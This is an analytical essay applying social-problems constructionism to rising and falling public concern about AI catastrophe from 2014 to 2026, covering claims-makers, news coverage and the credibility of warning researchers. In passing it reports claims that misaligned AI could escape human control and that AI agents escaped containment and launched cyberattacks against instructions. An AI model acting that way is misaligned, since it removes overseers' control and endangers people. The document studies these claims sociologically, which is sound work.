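# Claims-making and the social construction of concern about AI catastrophe

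## What does it mean to say that a social problem is constructed?

Constructionism, in the sociology of social problems, is the study of how people come to treat a condition as a public problem. Constructionists examine who complains about the condition, what evidence they offer, which audience they address and what results. Sociologists have applied this approach to child abuse, road rage, trans fats and many other problems. It can also be applied to the claim that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, which has reached a wide public since about 2014. People who make this claim argue that companies are building AI systems that may surpass human beings at most tasks, and that nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. They say a system with the wrong goals could escape human control and kill everyone or permanently strip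 humanity of power. Many add that people could use such systems to kill on a mass scale deliberately, for instance by designing a pathogen. Others reply that the danger is remote, or that talk of it draws attention away from harms already under way. Constructionists treat both the warnings and these replies as claims.

### From conditions to claims

Most people, and many textbooks, define a social problem as a condition or behaviour that harms large numbers of people. On this objectivist view, the sociologist's job is to find such conditions and explain them. Best and Harris (2013), in *Making Sense of Social Problems*, describe the difficulties with this definition. Nobody has settled how many people make a large number. The threshold might be 1,000 people, or 1 per cent of a country, which in the United States means at least 3 million. Harm is also hard to define, since it may be physical,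 economic or emotional, and people often disagree about whether there is any. Some Americans thought that same-sex marriage undermined society, while others thought it made society more stable. Even "social" is hard to define, because a flood looks like a natural disaster until somebody asks who decided where to build the levees.

Some textbooks set two tests for a social problem. Lumen Learning, a publisher of open course materials, requires that a condition has bad consequences for many people and that people generally recognise it as needing action. Constructionists kept only the second test.

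The American sociologist Herbert Blumer laid the groundwork for the idea that social problems are constructed in a 1971 article, *Social Problems as Collective Behavior*. He observed that sociologists had taken up problems the public already worried about rather than discovering them by studying society. Poverty was prominent in their work early in the twentieth century, almost vanished from it in the 1940s and early 1950s, and then returned, although there were poor people throughout. Blumer argued that a social problem comes into being through a process of collective definition, and that sociologists should study that process.

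Malcolm Spector and John Kitsuse turned this into a research programme, first in an article, *Social Problems* (1973), and then in a book, *Constructing Social Problems* (1977). The book opens with the complaint that sociology had no adequate definition of a social problem and had therefore never had a sociology of social problems. Spector and Kitsuse defined social problems as the activities of people who make and respond to claims about "putative conditions", meaning supposed or alleged ones. They chose the word "putative" so that the analyst would neither vouch for the condition nor deny it. The activities are ordinary and easy to observe. Schneider, in *The Challenges of Conceptualizing Social Problems*, quotes their list, which includes filing lawsuits, calling press conferences, writing letters of protest and setting up picket lines. On this definition, a condition is not a social problem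 until someone makes a claim about it, however bad it is, and such claims are enough to create a social problem to study even if the condition turns out not to exist.

Treating a social problem as constructed changes the question that the sociologist asks. Spector and Kitsuse asked whether a claim was viable, meaning whether it won adherents and lasted, and set aside whether it was valid. One of their cases was the American Psychiatric Association's response in the 1970s to charges that Soviet doctors were diagnosing political dissidents as mentally ill and confining them in hospitals. *Reflections on Constructing Social Problems* (Miller, 2018) recounts how they used the case to show that an analyst can trace how groups took up the charges, what causes they named and what evidence they cited, without ruling on whether the charges were sound. Constructionists have argued ever since over whether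 the analyst must avoid judging a claim's validity.

### Claims-makers and the parts of a claim

A claims-maker is anyone who tries to convince others that a troubling condition exists and that somebody should do something about it. In *Constructing a Social Problem*, Puttman takes this definition from the American sociologist Joel Best, whose textbook *Social Problems* supplies much of the field's vocabulary. Some claims-makers are insiders, such as government agencies, professional associations and well-connected lobbies. They have ready access to officials and the press and can sometimes get a policy changed without a public campaign. Outsiders lack that access, so they must first attract attention by marching, suing and courting reporters. Best and Harris write that politicians, religious leaders, journalists and celebrities can validate an issue more effectively than other people, as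 the actor George Clooney did for the killings in Darfur.

Howard Becker had already described some of these people in *Outsiders* (1963), a study of deviance. He called those who campaign over rules moral entrepreneurs, and distinguished rule creators from rule enforcers. The typical creator is a crusading reformer who sees an evil that existing rules fail to stop and feels compelled to create a new one. Enforcers, such as the police, take the rule on as a job. *Moral Entrepreneurship Revisited* (2015), a study of police officers who monitor cannabis-selling coffee shops in Rotterdam, recalls Becker's view that the enforcer is less naive and more pragmatic than the creator. Becker also noted that enforcers, to justify their posts, must show both that their work succeeds and that the evil persists. "Claims-maker" is a broader term that also covers people who want research or money rather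 than a new rule, and it does not suggest zealotry.

Best divides a claim into grounds, warrants and conclusions, adapting the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's analysis of arguments. Grounds state what is the case. According to Platts (2019), in *Analyzing the Social Construction of Media Claims*, American claims-makers today usually build grounds from a typifying example, a name and a statistic. They pick the example because it is shocking and memorable, so it is seldom typical. A name such as "road rage" turns scattered incidents into cases of one problem, and claims-makers tend to define it vaguely so that it covers more cases. The statistic gives the problem's scale, though Platts warns that such figures are often exaggerated or speculative. False grounds can still persuade an audience that believes them.

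Warrants are the reasons for acting on the grounds. They appeal to the audience's values or to sympathy for vulnerable victims. The civil rights movement, for example, contrasted segregation with the American promise of equal opportunity. Conclusions are the proposed remedies, which range from short-term goals such as press coverage to long-term goals such as passing a law.

People can agree about the facts and still construct different problems from them. Best and Harris give the example of public drunkenness. Someone who regards it as a sin will blame temptation and recommend prayer, someone who regards it as a crime will want prison, and someone who regards it as an illness will want treatment.

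### Drink-driving in the United States

Best follows a problem through six stages: claims-making, media coverage, public reaction, policy making, social problems work and policy outcomes. In "social problems work", officials and professionals apply a policy to particular people. The idea of such a sequence dates from around 1940, when Richard Fuller and Richard Myers proposed a "natural history" of social problems. The American campaign against drink-driving went through all six stages, though not strictly in order.

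Laws specifically against drinking and driving came long before any outcry. States passed the first ones just before the First World War, according to the traffic-safety site Science Serving Society. The offence carried little stigma for decades afterwards. The physician and historian Barron Lerner, in *How Americans Learned to Condemn Drunk Driving*, points to a change in where people drank. Before the Second World War, most public drinking took place in city bars, within reach of a tram or a bus. In the suburbs of the 1950s, an evening out ended with a drive home, while the brewer Schaefer advertised the "one beer to have when you're having more than one".

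The first influential claims-makers about drunk driving were experts. William Haddon, a physician and epidemiologist, began studying drunk drivers in the late 1950s, and by 1968 he was running the federal government's new road-safety agency. The *Alcohol and Highway Safety Report* of that year was the culmination of this work, and it estimated that alcohol contributed to 800,000 crashes and 25,000 deaths a year. Haddon had strong grounds for his claims and, as an insider, every kind of access. His work led to federal pilot programmes but not to a mass movement.

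Outsiders started the movement. Candy Lightner, a Californian, founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) in 1980 after a driver with earlier drink-driving convictions struck and killed her thirteen-year-old daughter, Cari. Campaigners quoted a death toll close to the one Haddon had published twelve years before, but they added a typifying example (a dead child and a repeat offender whom the courts had let go) and a warrant that needed no explaining. Their conclusions were equally plain, calling for heavier penalties and a higher drinking age.

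Newspapers and television took up the story, and in 1983 NBC broadcast a film about Lightner. Chapters of MADD opened across the country. President Reagan appointed a commission on drunk driving in 1982, and in 1984 Congress voted to withhold some federal highway money from any state that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The social problems work fell to police officers at sobriety checkpoints, judges, and instructors of compulsory alcohol-education classes, all enforcers in Becker's sense. Deaths in crashes involving drunk drivers fell by around half over the next three decades, though seat belts and safer cars account for some of that fall. The outcomes prompted further claims. MADD pressed for a lower legal limit on blood alcohol, and Lightner, who had left in 1985, later complained that the organisation had turned against drinking itself.

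Joseph Gusfield, another American sociologist, studied the problem just before MADD transformed it. In *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981), Gusfield examined how science, law and public ceremony had together defined road deaths as a problem of drinking drivers. One could also have blamed cars that crushed their occupants, suburbs with bars and no buses, or the companies that sold the drink. Public discussion focused instead on what Gusfield called the "killer drunk". *Drinking and Driving*, an encyclopedia entry, describes this figure as a villain who endangers the innocent for the sake of pleasure, in contrast to the social drinker who knows when to stop. Gusfield contrasted this image with what happened in court, where judges usually treated the offence lightly. Most people also knew drivers who drank and got home without an accident. The image accurately described some drinking drivers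 but left out the majority.

Gusfield calls the power to settle such a question problem ownership. In the sociologist Donileen Loseke's definition, which Miller quotes, a group owns a problem when the public recognises it as "the accepted authority on that problem". Researchers and federal safety officials had the strongest claim to own drink-driving in the 1970s. By the mid-1980s MADD owned it. Reporters went to MADD for comment, and legislators wanted its endorsement. Brewers never came close to owning the problem, and neither did planners, who might have proposed buses as an alternative to driving. Under MADD's ownership, policy concentrated on deterring and punishing the individual driver. Apart from the drinking age, measures aimed at the supply of alcohol or the bars that served it got much less attention. Haddon's career shows that this focus was a choice, since he came to put most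 of his effort into making cars and roads less lethal to anyone who crashed, drunk or sober.

The case fits Best's model well, which is a reason for caution. Miller has "serious concerns" about the natural-history approach because researchers who use it tend to pick campaigns that ended in laws and agencies. Claims that failed get far less study. A model drawn from successes describes what success looks like, but it cannot be used to predict how likely a new claim is to succeed, or whether a claim that has reached the newspapers will ever become law.

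### What "constructed" does not mean

Constructionists can call a problem constructed and still accept that the harm is real, although in everyday speech the word hints that somebody made it up. Haddon's 25,000 drink-driving deaths a year, for example, were real. Schneider (2018), in *Spector and Kitsuse’s ‘Radical’ Theory of Social Problems, Forty Years On*, insists that the two founders never denied reality. They distinguished the study of organised crime from the study of organised crime as a social problem, and their theory was about the second. Best and Harris likewise use "claim" for every assertion about a problem, whoever makes it, without implying belief or disbelief.

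False claims can succeed, and harmful conditions can go unrecognized as public problems. In Salem in the 1690s, ministers, magistrates and a hangman acted on claims about witches, although there were no witches. In societies whose law treated a wife as her husband's property, men beat their wives, but spousal abuse was not a public problem because people had no concept that would let them complain of it. Schneider's handbook chapter stresses that an absence of claims does not show how people live. Many harmful conditions have long histories without any recorded public claims, often because the people who suffered them had no voice or nobody would listen to them.

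A claim's viability can also change when the condition it describes does not. *Reefer Madness*, an American film of the 1930s, linked marijuana to insanity, assault and suicide, in line with a campaign to make the drug illegal. College audiences in the 1970s found it hilarious. Marijuana had not changed, and the laughter was no better evidence of its effects than the alarm had been. Similarly, neither widespread fear nor public indifference would show whether AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. Finding out who paid for a warning or who gains from it does not refute the warning, although it may help to explain why people heard it.

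### Constructionists and AI

Few constructionists have turned to AI so far. On 21 November 2025 Best and Brian Monahan, co-author of the textbook *Social Problems*, gave a workshop on the subject, announced by their publisher as *Problem or Panacea?* (2025). They planned to apply the book's framework to claims both for and against AI, and to what the announcement calls the "strange mix of utopian and cataclysmic forecasts". The subtitle's phrase "the legacy of technology panics" is less neutral, because calling an episode a panic implies that people feared more than they needed to. Analysts using the framework make that judgement late, if at all.

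Apart from a workshop on a textbook, there still appears to be little directly constructionist work on AI catastrophe. The approach grew out of case studies of crime, health, drugs and family life. The collection that Best and Harris edited covers topics from teenage suicide to casino smoking, and the chapter closest to the AI debate is John Barnshaw's on people who predicted financial collapse. Claims about AI catastrophe differ from the standard cases mainly in their grounds. Haddon could count wrecked cars and bodies, but people who warn of an AI catastrophe are describing something that has not happened. They have to draw their grounds from forecasts, theoretical arguments, laboratory experiments and smaller incidents, and their critics have no body count to cite either.

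## How did public attention to AI catastrophe rise and fall from 2014 to 2026?

Best's six stages describe a problem that keeps moving forward, but many problems stall, or lose the public's attention and later regain it. Two older models deal with attention directly and lead to different expectations about AI.

### Two models of attention

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the American economist Anthony Downs argued that public attention to domestic problems follows a cycle that has little to do with changes in the problems themselves. The cycle has five stages:

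1. **Pre-problem.** A bad condition exists and alarms some experts, but the public has not noticed. Conditions are usually worse at this point than they will be once people start to care.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Dramatic events frighten people, who are also confident that society can fix the problem quickly without changing much else.
3. **Realising the cost.** People learn that a solution would take a great deal of money and real sacrifices, and that part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit many of them. Downs's example was the car, which causes smog and also takes millions of people where they want to go.
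4. **Gradual decline.** Some people get discouraged, some push the thought away because it threatens them, and others grow bored. By then another problem is usually entering its own second stage.
5. **Post-problem.** The issue gets little attention apart from "spasmodic recurrences of interest", though parts of it may become attached to some newer problem. Agencies founded during the alarm usually survive, so average attention stays higher than it was before the cycle began.

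Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle. These problems hurt only a minority, usually less than 15 per cent of the population, and the suffering comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. They also lack intrinsic excitement, or have lost it, as urban poverty did when riots left the television news.

Downs based the cycle on his impression of American environmentalism and did not measure attention. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the idea on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, consistent with the cycle, but activity did not fall back to its old level. In five areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, including defence and welfare, activity averaged 66 per cent higher after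 the peak decade than before it. Government reorganisation is only a rough measure of public concern, but the result supports Downs's remark that institutions remain after attention to a problem fades.

In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk argued that the idea of an orderly sequence is too crude. A problem can be at several stages at once, and its fate depends on what else is competing with it. They treated attention as a scarce resource that problems compete for in public arenas, which include newspapers, television, films, legislatures, courts, charitable foundations and scientific societies. Each arena has a carrying capacity. A newspaper has only so many columns, and a legislative committee can hold only so many hours of hearings. Individuals, once they have dealt with their own lives, have only a little "surplus compassion"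 for anything else. The number of social problems therefore depends on the capacity of the arenas, not on the number of harmful conditions. Unless capacity grows, one problem usually rises at the expense of others.

Social problems compete with each other for space, as drink-driving does with unemployment. Accounts of the same problem also compete for acceptance, so road deaths may be blamed on the "killer drunk" or on the badly designed car. Dramatic and simple versions have an advantage, as do those that suit powerful groups or touch on deep cultural themes. But symbols lose their drama when they fill every arena. Editors and politicians then look for something else, and a problem needs new events or new images to keep its place. Each arena also has its own calendar of sessions, elections or grant rounds, which affects when it can take up a problem.

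A problem that grows in one arena tends to spread to others, because journalists read each other's work, legislators watch the press, and foundations fund research on whatever the public seems worried about. A small group willing to spend time and money on a problem can also keep it going in one arena even if it fails in most others. Hilgartner and Bosk expected the pressures for and against growth to produce "successive waves of problem definitions".

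### The first wave and the quiet years

Before 2014, the Singularity Institute, an American organisation founded in 2000, and a group around the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford wrote about AI catastrophe for a small readership. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, and warnings from the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk brought the idea to the general press. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, a win that many experts had expected to take another decade.

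News coverage of AI grew quickly in these years. Several of the studies reviewed in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) date the increase to between 2014 and 2016. One of them found that about 40 per cent of all mentions of AI between 1991 and 2018 came in articles from 2018. Most of this coverage was favourable, especially when it concerned business or health care, and warnings about catastrophe were a small part of it. A study of thirty years of *New York Times* coverage, cited in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), found that fear of losing control of AI grew alongside hope for its medical uses.

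The media researchers Dennis Nguyen and Erik Hekman, who followed four British and American outlets over eleven years, found that reporting on AI declined after 2018 and suggested that a cycle of hype had peaked that year. References to risk seem to have fallen as well. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, cite another study by Nguyen in which 47 per cent of articles centred on AI explicitly discussed risks, with such mentions dropping by 2020 and 2021. The risks in that study were cybercrime, disinformation, surveillance and biased data. Claims about catastrophe may also have declined, but these figures do not count them separately.

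### The jump after ChatGPT

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) counted 748 headlines about ChatGPT and AI that December and 2,716 the following February, when Microsoft relaunched its search engine with OpenAI's technology.

Ryazanov and colleagues made the most careful comparison of coverage before and after the launch. They collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 heavily visited, free English-language news sites, covering the six months on either side of the launch. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold, though the paper's abstract calls the rise tenfold. Software tagged every sentence about AI with the kind of situation its words described, such as a warning or a person at risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related tag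 rose modestly, from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent, but because total coverage had grown so much, the number of such articles per month rose more than sevenfold.

Two people also read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two thirds of the later ones. Much of the increase came from fraud, cheating and other specific abuses. Broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 per cent by one reader's count and from 16 to 30.5 per cent by the other's. Some of these sentences were presumably about catastrophe, but phrases such as "the dangers of AI" are too vague to be sure.

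Coverage kept growing after 2023. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, searched 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles published between 2016 and 2025 for those that contained both a term for AI and a term for risk or uncertainty. Such articles rose from 0.31 per cent of the newspaper's output in 2016 to 7.70 per cent in 2025, with the sharpest rise after 2022. However, an article could match the search by mentioning AI in one paragraph and an unrelated crisis in another. Shen used a statistical model to sort the matching articles into 18 topics and read the 20 most typical articles in each. In four topics, at most three of the 20 were about harm from AI.

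Catastrophe accounts for little of this growth. Shen matched the remaining 14 topics to a standard list of AI risks and found that none fit the category for unsafe or failing AI systems, which would include loss of control. The *Journal* did run such stories, including one about a "godfather of AI" who still feared human extinction, but they did not form a separate topic. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) measured the proportion directly, using OpenAI's model GPT-4o to find and classify the harms described in English-language news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of 16,312 articles that reported harms, 7.24 per cent mentioned existential risks, including extinction and loss of control, while 50.6 per cent mentioned societal risks such as lost jobs and political deception. When the researchers checked the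 model's classifications against 1,060 hand-labelled summaries, about 15 per cent were in a plainly wrong category. An error of that size could shift the 7 per cent figure noticeably, but it is unlikely to explain the sevenfold gap.

Attention also differed between arenas. Bruinsma and colleagues found 74 opinion pieces about AI in Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. Of these, 31 argued about short-term risks, 11 argued about long-term risks, meaning hypothetical or existential threats, and 32 made no argument about risk. Articles on short-term risk increased most after ChatGPT was released. Politicians wrote 14 of the pieces, none of which dealt with long-term risk.

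Concern about AI catastrophe reached governments within months in 2023. In March an open letter called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems, and in May the US Senate questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about regulation. In November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Official action then generated more news, an example of the feedback between arenas that Hilgartner and Bosk described. Shen examined the largest spikes in one group of *Journal* stories, nominally about misinformation, and found that most followed events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, American executive orders and safety pledges by technology companies.

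### Competitiveness and the return of alarm

In 2024 and 2025 the emphasis in government shifted from preventing disaster to staying ahead of other countries. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI when he returned to office in January 2025. At an international summit in Paris the next month, Vice-President J. D. Vance said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". By then the American government openly favoured speeding AI up. Anthis and colleagues studied newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 and interviewed 57 AI professionals. They identify whether to slow AI down or speed it up as one of the main disputes through which people make sense of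 the technology.

Legislators were still interested in regulation, however. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Senators had many reasons to vote that way, including protecting children and musicians' rights, so the vote shows that AI had become an active political issue, but not that senators feared a catastrophe. Coverage of AI and risk made up about 25 times as large a share of the *Journal*'s output in 2025 as in 2016.

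Alarm about AI catastrophe returned in September 2026, and attention surged as people from inside the AI companies issued public warnings. The news studies described above all end before then, so they cannot show whether this surge was larger than the one in 2023.

### Belief and rank

Counts of news stories measure what editors publish, not whether readers believe a claim or how much they care about it compared with issues such as food prices. Polls can measure both belief and concern, but with separate questions.

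Many people already believed that AI might threaten humanity before most of the news coverage appeared. In a 2015 Monmouth University poll, 44 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat worried that intelligent machines could threaten the existence of the human race. When Monmouth asked again in early 2023, 55 per cent were, a real increase but a small one compared with the growth in news coverage. In April 2023, YouGov found that 46 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race on Earth. The gap between the two 2023 figures is probably due more to wording and method than to a change in opinion over a few weeks. For the same reason, a poll taken during the surge of September 2026 can show a trend only if it repeats a question from an earlier year.

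Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, without giving them a list. In 2023 they named inflation, immigration and the government far more often than AI. A person can sincerely tell one pollster that AI might end humanity and still not think of it when another asks about the country's problems.

Public concern about pollution had a similar history. *Environment an enduring concern*, published by the American research institute Resources for the Future, reviewed a decade of polling and reported that pollution had largely disappeared from the problems people named unprompted, although support for environmental protection had lasted. An analyst who looked at only one of these measures could have concluded that Americans had stopped caring, or missed that other worries had displaced pollution.

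Elections are a stricter test than polls of how AI ranks among public concerns, because a campaign has room for few issues. Hilgartner and Bosk note that strategists build campaigns around a handful of issues, and that consultants at one training seminar told candidates to pick a single theme and stick to it. A candidate in the US midterm elections of November 2026 who paid for advertisements about AI had less money for ones about prices or health care. Counts of advertisements and voters' reasons for their choices are therefore better evidence of AI's rank than any poll question about extinction. Even this evidence needs careful reading, because someone who opposes a local data centre and someone who fears human extinction may vote for the same candidate, and the result will not show their different reasons.

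### How well the models fit

The turn toward competitiveness only partly resembles Downs's third stage, in which the public realises what sacrifices a solution would require. Slowing AI down would have meant giving up products that hundreds of millions of people already used and, in the view of many officials, an advantage over China. But governments, rather than the public, emphasised these sacrifices, and the general boredom that Downs expected did not follow. Press attention to AI's risks kept rising, and alarm about catastrophe returned in 2026. Downs's model fits the quiet years after 2018 no better, because interest declined before anyone had seriously proposed a remedy that required sacrifices.

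Downs's own conditions help explain why his model fits poorly. AI meets one of them, since it benefits a powerful minority and many users. But the people who warn of catastrophe say it would strike everyone, so there is no suffering minority for the rest to forget. The subject also remains exciting because companies release new and more capable systems every few months. Downs could fairly reply that he allowed for occasional revivals and for higher average attention after the first peak, but these allowances make the model hard to refute. The return of attention counts against him only if it is larger and lasts longer than a "spasmodic" recurrence, and he did not say how large or long that would be.

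Hilgartner and Bosk's model more easily explains a problem that was losing ground in the White House while gaining space in newspapers. It has a similar weakness, though, because some combination of competition, drama and feedback could explain almost any problem's career after the fact. Its most testable prediction is that one problem grows at the expense of others, but the studies of AI news did not look for what AI displaced. Some of the growth may have displaced nothing. For example, Shen's total counts an article on bank lending that now includes a paragraph about AI, even though it is still an article on bank lending. News sites and social media also have far more room than the newspapers and three television networks that Hilgartner and Bosk had in mind.

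### Why attention came back

New events and capabilities are the simplest explanation of the waves, though capability alone does not seem to be enough. AlphaGo came during the first wave and ChatGPT just before the second, and coverage multiplied within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Similarly, scientists' warnings about climate change got little public notice in the United States until the heat and drought of 1988. But when OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, few people outside the industry noticed, even though it was a large advance over earlier language models. ChatGPT was built on a descendant of GPT-3, and anyone could try it for free. At the end of 2022, the public's experience of AI changed as much as the technology did. Ryazanov and colleagues do not claim that ChatGPT's launch caused the change in language they measured.

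Organised sponsors may influence what people say about AI more than when they pay attention to it. By 2023 a network of institutes, donors and researchers had spent years developing the argument about catastrophe, and it could offer journalists a ready account of what ChatGPT might lead to. But the same network was active between 2019 and 2022, with growing funds, while the press paid less attention. Its efforts cannot by themselves explain the timing of the jump in attention, although without them the public might have treated ChatGPT mainly as a problem of cheating in schools.

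Attention could also have grown because people connected AI to older grievances about jobs, children's use of the internet, electricity bills and the power of large companies. Downs anticipated this kind of connection. The explanation fits the news counts well, since societal harms appeared in about seven times as many articles as existential ones. It fits the September 2026 surge less well, because the accompanying warnings were about catastrophe. The grievances may still have enlarged the audience for those warnings by first making people distrust the companies.

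Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by counting catastrophe claims daily in several countries, separately from other AI news. If events drive attention, the count should jump after major releases even where no organisation is campaigning. If sponsors drive it, the count should follow their spending and publicity, including in months without a notable release. Testing the third explanation would require surveying the same people repeatedly, to see whether those whose employer starts replacing staff, or whose town gets a data centre, later become more worried about extinction or only angrier about AI. Hilgartner and Bosk proposed collecting two other kinds of data that would help, on how each arena divides its resources among competing problems over time and on the careers of the people who promote those problems. The career data would show whether those who warned about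 AI in 2026 had been doing so since 2014 or had moved from other causes once the subject began to attract attention.

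## Who makes the claims, and what gives them authority?

The best-known people who warn of AI catastrophe are theorists from outside the AI industry, people famous for work in other fields, researchers who helped found modern AI research and later became critics, and people who run or work for the companies that build AI systems.

The theorists were the first to organise around the claim. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who according to TIME did not attend high school or college, founded the Singularity Institute and has warned for more than two decades that powerful AI would probably kill everyone. Nick Bostrom had a post at Oxford, but as a philosopher. Their authority came from having thought about the question before almost anyone else, which impressed only people who read their arguments. They were outsiders in Best's sense and needed better-connected people to repeat the claim, as Stephen Hawking,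 Elon Musk and Bill Gates did in 2014 and 2015.

The pioneers have a more obvious claim to be heard. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio developed much of the neural-network research that current systems depend on, and Stuart Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Russell was warning the public by 2014, but Hinton and Bengio did not begin until 2023. Among company executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have said publicly that AI could cause human extinction, a claim manufacturers rarely make about their own products. Musk belongs to two of these groups, having given $10 million for AI safety research in 2015 and co-founded OpenAI the same year. He later started an AI company of his own.

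### Borrowed prestige

In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) compiled a chronology of the famous commentators' warnings from 2014 to 2018 and traced them from the press into government documents. Galanos concluded that the commentators had undeniable expertise in their own fields but questionable knowledge of AI. Reporters and officials had treated reputations earned in physics or business as authority on AI. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos said that Hawking and Musk had influenced discussion of AI policy despite knowing little or nothing about how to program AI.

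A draft European Parliament report of May 2016 contains the kind of language Galanos had in mind. It raises the possibility that AI could surpass human intellect within a few decades and endanger the survival of the species. A chronology can show that such wording came after the famous warnings and resembles them, but it is weaker evidence that the warnings caused it, because officials could also have read Bostrom or talked to researchers.

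*The role of experts in the public perception of risk* (2020), a study of Twitter data from 2007 to 2018, supports Galanos on timing. It found that users mostly associated the risk of AI with existential risk, and that this association became popular after the last quarter of 2014. Since no disaster had occurred, the study attributes the change to public statements by experts. But Musk and Hawking made their most quoted warnings in that same quarter. If the study counts them as experts, it uses "expertise" for what Galanos would call borrowed prestige.

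Writing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, Krakovna (2015) noted the media's fixation on Musk, Hawking and Gates and pointed readers to a list of prominent AI researchers' views. The blogger Scott Alexander had compiled the list and included only researchers who had made several strong statements in favour of extreme risk or a near-term "singularity", so it showed that some serious researchers were worried but not how many were unworried. In a 2019 talk called *AI hype and experts*, Galanos questioned the expertise behind the survey data in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Only 29 of the 170 respondents came from a list of the hundred most cited AI authors. Another 115 had attended conferences on the philosophy of AI or on human-level AI, whose attendees were already interested in the subject.

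Galanos's account holds up fairly well as a history of 2014 to 2018, although Russell, who co-authored Hawking's first newspaper article on the subject in May 2014, is an exception. The account no longer describes who speaks to governments, because some of those people clearly know AI well. On 23 September 2026, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio told the council's members that AI agents had already escaped containment and, against instructions, launched cyberattacks. Three weeks later, he and Hinton were among the signatories of another appeal, as Nichols (2026) reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*.

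It is harder to settle whether they have the relevant knowledge. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish people who can do a field's work from people who can only discuss it competently with those who do. Hinton can do the work of neural-network research, but a prediction of catastrophe draws on several fields. Machine-learning researchers can judge whether training gives a system reliable goals. Judging what a hostile system could do to eight billion people also requires knowledge of biology, computer security and war, and judging whether governments would act in time requires knowledge of politics. A comment on an effective-altruist forum, under the question *Is there an equally high level of expert consensus*, calls technical AI researchers perhaps the best available experts but still not good ones, because their job is to make local progress, not to forecast its worldwide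 effects. By that standard Hinton also speaks outside his field, though his field is much closer to the subject than Hawking's.

The pioneers also disagree with each other, so deferring to Turing Award winners does not settle the matter. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 award with Hinton and Bengio for the same body of research, but he has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI will wipe out humanity.

### Why a defector persuades

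Audiences give special weight to someone who leaves an organisation and then warns about what it is doing, partly because the person seems to be speaking against their own interest. American courts admit certain second-hand statements that damaged the speaker for a similar reason, since people seldom say such things unless they believe them. A defector also appears to know things outsiders cannot, and has usually given something up. These are good reasons to think the person is sincere, but much weaker reasons to think they are right, since people do sacrifice careers for mistaken beliefs.

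Hinton left Google in May 2023. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, he wanted to speak freely about risk, having concluded that general AI was much closer than he used to think. He risked little by the usual measures, since he was 75 and had already made his career. He did not accuse Google of anything, and said publicly that it had behaved very responsibly. He was convincing because he was casting doubt on his own life's work, which he told the *New York Times* a part of him now regretted. His credibility depended little on inside knowledge. One of his main reasons was that copies of a digital network can share what they learn far faster than human brains can, a claim any researcher could examine without having worked at Google.

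Jacob Coxon had none of this standing. When he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, he was 27 and almost unknown, and a former colleague quoted in *Who is Jacob Coxon* (2026) called him a "normal researcher". He posted on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". By the next day the post had more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI, posted a very similar warning when he resigned in May 2024, and it got 6.1 million views. A post announcing a resignation from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 got about a million.

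Coxon's reach therefore had little to do with his rank. Lichtenberg attributes it to existing public anger about data centres, and suggests that an "availability cascade", in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it, also contributed. A cascade can spread true and false warnings equally well, so 115 million views are not evidence that Coxon was right. Gizmodo reports that he gave the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before posting, so some of the attention was also planned.

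Coxon's job added to his credibility. He had worked for about three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a vast body of text, so he was helping to make the systems more capable. Safety researchers who warn of danger are also saying that their own speciality matters, whereas Coxon was saying that his should slow down. In a TIME interview, reprinted in The Bhutanese as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he said that he "definitely" regretted some of that work.

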